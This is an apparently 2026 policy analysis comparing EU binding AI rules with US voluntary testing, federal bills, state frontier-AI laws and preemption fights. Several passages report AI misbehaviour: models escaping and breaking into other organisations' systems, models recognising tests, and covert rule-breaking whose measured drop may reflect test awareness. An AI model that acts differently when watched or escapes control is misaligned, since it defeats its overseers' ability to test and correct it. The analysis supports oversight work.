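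The yearly audit would check whether a company follows its own framework, while the verifier would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The July text defines good enough as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could allow a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one. A company could argue that faster drug discovery justified some added risk of a biological attack, and the verifier would have to weigh that benefit against the risk, although nobody can measure either well.

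Verifiers would need a federal license and have to show they were independent of the AI industry. They could see a company's unredacted records at any time, and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce secretary. Andrew Freedman, whose organization Fathom promotes this approach, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules.

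Competition could also reward lenient verifiers, since developers choose whom to hire. The bill's main safeguard is to revoke a verifier's license if the models it checked turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to act on its advice. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but the penalty might come only after an accident.

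### Penalties and emergency orders

Under the July version, breaking the reporting, audit or verification rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day. The AI Act's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. Ignoring exchange rates, a single violation at that daily rate would take 600 days to cost as much. The daily fine gives a company more reason to fix a lasting problem, such as a missing framework, than to avoid a one-day lapse.

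The Commerce secretary could also suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer used it only internally. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days, but the secretary could renew it with new findings. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying could cost $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

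This section of the July version would be the only basis for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it would limit the government as well as the companies. The June export controls on two Anthropic models had no comparable time limit or hearing. Officials could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, so developers' protection might depend on the reason officials gave.

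### Licenses and government evaluators

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The EU AI Act has no such requirement for general-purpose models, and Executive Order 14409 does not authorize one.

In practice the difference may be smaller. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's handling of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back at officials' request, formalized government approval of new models. Hashim and colleagues likewise see the MONITOR Act as putting the administration's current approach into law. A statutory license could improve on that approach if it came with published criteria and a right of appeal. It would also cover companies that now feel free to refuse. But every covered release would have to wait for a decision, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

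Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The European Commission has no clear power to do either. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If an escaped model broke into a company's systems, that company might then have a simpler claim than the plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, who rely on a computer fraud law.

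The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could, for example, require a person to approve each model-designed experiment before the experiment runs. The AI Act requires developers to manage the risk of losing control of a model, but does not explicitly let the Commission limit how fast models improve.

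Jacobs promised civil penalties and emergency powers when she and her cosponsors published an outline of the bill in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law in March 2027, the evaluators might not be in place until September 2028.

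### The accord and the chances of a federal law

The White House accord leaves room for a later law, but as far as is publicly known, Trump has not asked Congress for one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that he still opposed regulation. The FRONTIER Act would write the accord's promise of an outside auditor into law. The July version included two requirements that the accord lacks: it barred financial interests between auditor and developer, apart from payment for the work, and it made the redacted findings public.

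Any of these proposals that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, according to Hashim and colleagues. Democratic control should make hearings and votes easier to get. But a bill needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so Democrats could not make testing compulsory without support from either Trump or many Republicans.

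Some Republicans want binding rules. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing of powerful models by the Department of Energy before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But this support is still far from producing a law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, and none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

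Developers may also prefer a weaker law to a stronger one. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

### What California and New York require

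California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It uses the same 10^26 threshold as the FRONTIER Act and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

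New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Unlike the EU's AI Office, none of these states has the power to demand a model's weights and test the model.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced this focus on transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that relied more on liability and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The narrower approach made agreement easier but leaves gaps. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally count an event as a critical incident only if it causes actual harm, such as injury or loss of property. The July FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a model, so it would probably have covered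 the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 if they exceeded the computing threshold.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | SB 53 remains in force |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft, with three years of preemption | Its authors moved its core into the FRONTIER Act |
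| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption | Trahan's revision keeps stronger state laws |
| September 2026 | Senate draft that would override state laws | Not law by early December |

The 2025 moratorium was part of a large budget bill. To keep it within Senate budget rules, its supporters tied it to federal broadband money, which a state could get only by suspending its AI rules (Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*), but the moratorium still failed.

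Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of these laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deception overrides state rules that make AI systems change truthful answers. Finally, he called for a proposal to Congress.

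The attorney general created the task force in January 2026, and the White House sent Congress its recommendations, including preemption, in March. In April, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, and Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May. That dispute was about uses of AI such as hiring, so it is weak evidence about whether California can require developers to report safety incidents.

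None of these steps has displaced SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) was still examining in November how California should implement the law, and argued that the state's choices would matter well beyond its borders. The order had a basic legal weakness because a president cannot cancel a state law by himself. He needs a federal statute that already overrides it or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional. One likely constitutional argument is that California is regulating business in other states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on how farmers treat pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

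The bills in Congress had a firmer legal basis but met political opposition. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had drawn significant criticism over preemption before the June draft appeared. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the wording could displace several state laws on developers, including all three frontier laws. Some conservatives objected too. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a non-starter, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

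The July bill limited preemption to the subjects it regulated itself: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. It was unclear whether existing state laws on these subjects would survive. The official summary said that states could not impose "new" obligations, which suggests that they would, but it also named SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. In September, Senate negotiators were still considering a broader deal that would override state laws in return for a legal duty of care and a federal power to block models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

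### One national standard or many state laws?

Supporters of a national standard, including the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), want to avoid fifty different sets of state rules. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting policy for everyone. Complying with different deadlines and definitions also takes time that safety staff could spend testing models.

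The patchwork of state laws on frontier safety is still small. Three states have laws built around the same kind of document, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on publishing safety frameworks. A company that already follows the EU Code has done much of the work needed to comply with these state laws. The patchwork argument for a federal standard is stronger for the many state laws on hiring, chatbots and other uses, where the rules differ more. It would also be stronger if states began requiring their own audits, because a developer might then have to pay several auditors to check the same safeguards.

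The federal government has better information about some dangers, including secret intelligence on biological weapons and cyberattacks. That is a good reason for federal testing, but a weaker reason to stop California from requiring a public safety plan. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a comparable federal rule in place of its own incident reporting, so some duplication can be avoided without preemption.

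Opponents of preemption worry that it would remove working rules and put little in their place. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. The July FRONTIER Act partly addressed this objection. Its audits and verifiers went beyond SB 53, and it let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules if the federal government did not. The Foundation for American Innovation welcomed the bill for generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

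There is also a practical case for offering companies some preemption. A single standard is one of the main things they could gain from a federal law, so a bill that leaves every state law in place gives them less reason to support it. The revised FRONTIER Act may therefore be harder to pass than the July version, though it may also be better policy.

If Congress ended state safety laws on the day a federal law passed, developers could be left with neither set of duties until the federal ones took effect. The July bill would have given developers at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to apply. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state requirement in force until the federal one that replaces it takes effect.

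## What is known about the effects of each approach?

The effects of EU law are hard to separate from those of voluntary cooperation in the US, because the largest developers sell the same models in both places. The clearest effect of a binding duty so far is a sharp rise in published summaries of training data. Voluntary cooperation has let US officials test new models more often and earlier, but the public has seen few of the results. There is no good evidence yet that either approach has prevented serious harm.

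### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public, such as where their training data came from and how they enforce their usage rules. Two researchers scored each answer separately. Companies could then dispute the results or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points. The final average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

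The fall in transparency is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged and made many others stricter. Seven companies prepared their own reports for the index, down from 14 the year before, and companies that do this tend to score much higher. Still, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

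Companies that had signed at least part of the EU's Code of Practice scored 11 points higher on average than the others. The researchers don't attribute this gap to the Code, which was published halfway through their work. They assessed models that companies had chosen as their flagships in May 2025, two months before the Code was published. The gap also depends heavily on two companies. It shrinks to about 4 points without IBM, but is about 12 without both IBM and AI21 Labs, the only high scorer that hadn't signed.

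The type of customer seems to matter more. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, more than twice the average for those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has more reason to ask questions. This partly supports leaving disclosure to the market. But buyers have little reason to ask on behalf of other people, such as a novelist whose books are in the training data. Companies averaged only 15 percent on questions about the size, makeup and accessibility of that data.

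### Disclosure after the EU duties began

Blankvoort and colleagues found four published training data summaries in January 2026. That month, Google and OpenAI told journalists that they were still working out what the law required. In early August, just after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, there were at least 39 published summaries.

The law is the best explanation for most of the increase, because the summaries follow an EU template and no US federal rule requires anything similar. Newer models and a more thorough search may account for part of it. The timing suggests that the threat of a fine mattered more than the duty itself, which had applied since August 2025. Most of the summaries were mediocre, however, so the law has increased their number more than their quality.

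There is less sign of a wider improvement. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) checked public documents for 39 models against 21 questions based on the AI Act. They work at Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing and digital identity company, and wanted to help public bodies choose models. Models from companies that had signed the Code averaged 27.6 points out of 42, compared with 26.3 for the rest.

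| Share of available points | Models from signatories | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and deployment | 63% | 47% |
| Training and data | 45% | 51% |
| Computing power and energy | 6% | 17% |

Dalerci and colleagues conclude that signing the Code does not lead companies to be more open about training data or computing. Their results don't fully support this, because many of the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, came out before the EU duties began. The non-signers also include more research projects and open-weight models, whose makers tend to publish more about training. The comparison is better evidence about which companies sign the Code than about what they do afterward.

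European developers don't seem to score higher either. In the German study, American models scored higher on average than European ones. In the transparency index, the French company Mistral scored lowest among the companies that had signed the whole Code.

The Code has had some influence on what companies write. Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework after the Code named it as a systemic risk, and Wan and colleagues see a connection. One of the index's leaders helped write the Code, which may bias that reading, but the match is close enough to make the connection plausible. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI also explained how its safety work fits the Code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

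Public documents can't show the whole effect of the AI Act because developers send their most detailed safety information to the AI Office in confidence. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favor this kind of private disclosure. A company could therefore tell regulators much more than before while its score on a public index stayed the same.

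### What tests before release can miss

Only four of the 13 companies in the transparency index tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time. Only IBM released enough code for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Such overlap can make a model look safer than it is. For example, a model trained on a well-known list of dangerous requests may refuse every request on the list but still answer one that is worded differently.

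Models can also recognize when they are being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro would give a randomly chosen test a higher rating than a randomly chosen transcript from real use 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the human comparison group reached 92 percent. Newer models are probably better at this.

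Recognizing a test matters if it changes how a model behaves. In another 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. Its rate of covert misbehavior in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but its output also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. The researchers could not rule out that recognizing the tests explained part of the improvement.

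Even accurate test results can go out of date, because people find ways to get more out of a model after its release. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that many such methods, including better tools and prompts, improved test scores as much as using five times the computing power in training would have. This is a good reason to repeat tests after release, which both the Code and CAISI's agreements provide for.

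These problems affect both the EU and the US. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test could mislead testers from CAISI and the AI Office equally, and external evaluators can have too little time in either place. Five of the 13 companies in the index named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that did not.

The EU may be better placed to detect whether a model has recognized a test, because the Commission has the power to inspect the model's internal state. But there is no public evidence that the Commission has used this power yet.

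Neither approach prevented the break-ins of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code and had testing agreements with CAISI when their models entered other organizations' systems. That is a serious failure, but we can't infer from it how many other incidents the rules or tests may have prevented.

### Has EU law delayed AI products?

Companies have launched many AI products late in the EU. In the best-known cases, though, the main dispute was about other laws:

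| Product | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Order from Italy's privacy regulator |
| Google Bard | Reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its US launch | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
| Meta AI | Meta paused its EU launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | Irish concerns about training on users' posts |
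| Apple Intelligence | Reached EU iPhones about five months after American ones, in spring 2025 | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | Reached the EU in February 2025, almost three months after its US launch | OpenAI gave no specific legal reason |

All of these delays began before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models started to apply. Companies may already have been preparing for the Act. Meta complained in 2024 about the unpredictability of European regulation in general, and its license for the Llama 3.2 models that could process images excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. But its dispute with regulators at the time was mainly about privacy.

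There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case since then of a developer withholding a model from the EU because of the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Such cases could have gone undocumented, because companies rarely have to explain a late launch.

The two clearest cases of a government delaying powerful models in 2026 were both in the United States: the staged release of GPT-5.6, and the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 everywhere. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) called the withdrawal a "wake-up call" in its headline. When the US government relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 in late June, it first cleared Anthropic to restore access for certain US organizations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). A country can therefore delay models without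 a licensing law, and the delay can affect customers abroad.

### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of compliance costs date from 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and concern high-risk products such as hiring software. In a study for the European Commission, which had an interest in showing that its proposal was affordable, the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated that a company with no relevant safeguards would spend about €29,000 on compliance for a €170,000 system, or 17 percent of the system's cost. The Commission assumed that companies already did some of the work and arrived at €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4 percent.

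The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, estimated the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. The CEPS researchers objected that the Center had applied their 17 percent figure to all AI investment, although they expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk. This objection seems right, and correcting for it would remove most of the €31 billion. The Commission's figure may be too low for small companies, which are less likely to have safeguards already. It also leaves out the cost of setting up a quality management system, which could be far more than the cost for a single product.

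Nobody can check either estimate against experience yet, because the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

For developers of general-purpose models, much of the cost of compliance is probably fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a small project's budget. IBM told Wan and colleagues that it had spent about $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model. If documentation and tests cost $300,000, they would add 3 percent to the cost of that model but 0.03 percent to the cost of a $1 billion model. The EU reduces this burden by exempting smaller models from the safety duties and open-source developers from some of the paperwork.

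### European access to Claude Mythos

There is no public confirmation that any EU authority got access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had test results for it by July.

The EU did get access to its successor, Mythos 5. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released the model to selected partners three months earlier. The negotiations took five months, according to the headline of BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), so they probably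 began over Mythos Preview.

The exact gap between the EU and the US isn't known because neither government has published the date US agencies first got Mythos 5. Some federal agencies could use it from late June, about eleven weeks before Regnier's announcement. They may have had it earlier for testing.

The Commission gained its power to demand access to models on 2 August, five weeks before ENISA's access to Mythos 5 became public. The new power may not explain that access, since Regnier spoke of "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and the Commission probably couldn't have demanded the model if Anthropic had not yet offered it to anyone in the EU. ENISA also already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the EU market for only a week. The same law applied to both companies, so the difference in access probably came from how willing each was to share its model and, in Anthropic's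 case, perhaps from the US export controls.

### The case for binding rules

A law applies even to companies that would rather not take part. Participation in the transparency index was voluntary, and only seven of the 23 companies its researchers contacted agreed to prepare reports. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies focused on business customers, but neither reason would excuse a developer from the AI Act.

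Legal duties also let officials demand information when companies don't provide enough voluntarily. The AI Office could demand more from OpenAI and Anthropic when the documents they volunteered about the summer's incidents proved insufficient. OpenAI declined to answer questions from two members of Congress, who had no comparable power of their own.

Coverage is less complete in practice than the rules require. Many training data summaries were still missing in August. When some companies ignore a duty, those that comply can be at a disadvantage until the regulator acts.

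Binding rules have also lasted longer. Biden's reporting duty ended with his executive order, while the EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule and survived the Digital Omnibus. A statute offers good protection against a new president's change of policy, but lawmakers can still amend it, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk products before they applied.

### The case for voluntary cooperation

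Governments can start testing models by agreement with developers much sooner than they can pass a law. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. By early December, the Commission had not announced any compulsory evaluations. It had held that power for only four months, because the EU took more than five years to get from a proposal to enforcement.

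Speed is a strong advantage when a new model can do something dangerous that its predecessor couldn't. The quality of the tests is harder to judge because the government has published so little about its testing of American models.

The US can also draw on secret knowledge, since NSA staff may know of attack methods that no public test covers. This expertise would also be available under mandatory testing if Congress required developers to give the agency access. Developers may share more with officials who can't fine them, which is an advantage more specific to voluntary testing, but the evidence is mixed. Developers have let CAISI test models with reduced safeguards, while Anthropic took months to agree on access with the EU even before the Commission could fine anyone.

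Officials can also revise a voluntary system quickly. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Adding a duty to the AI Act would take much longer.

But companies and their customers can't rely on arrangements that change so easily. A hospital or bank planning to use GPT-5.6 in June, for example, could not have learned from any published rule when the model would become available.
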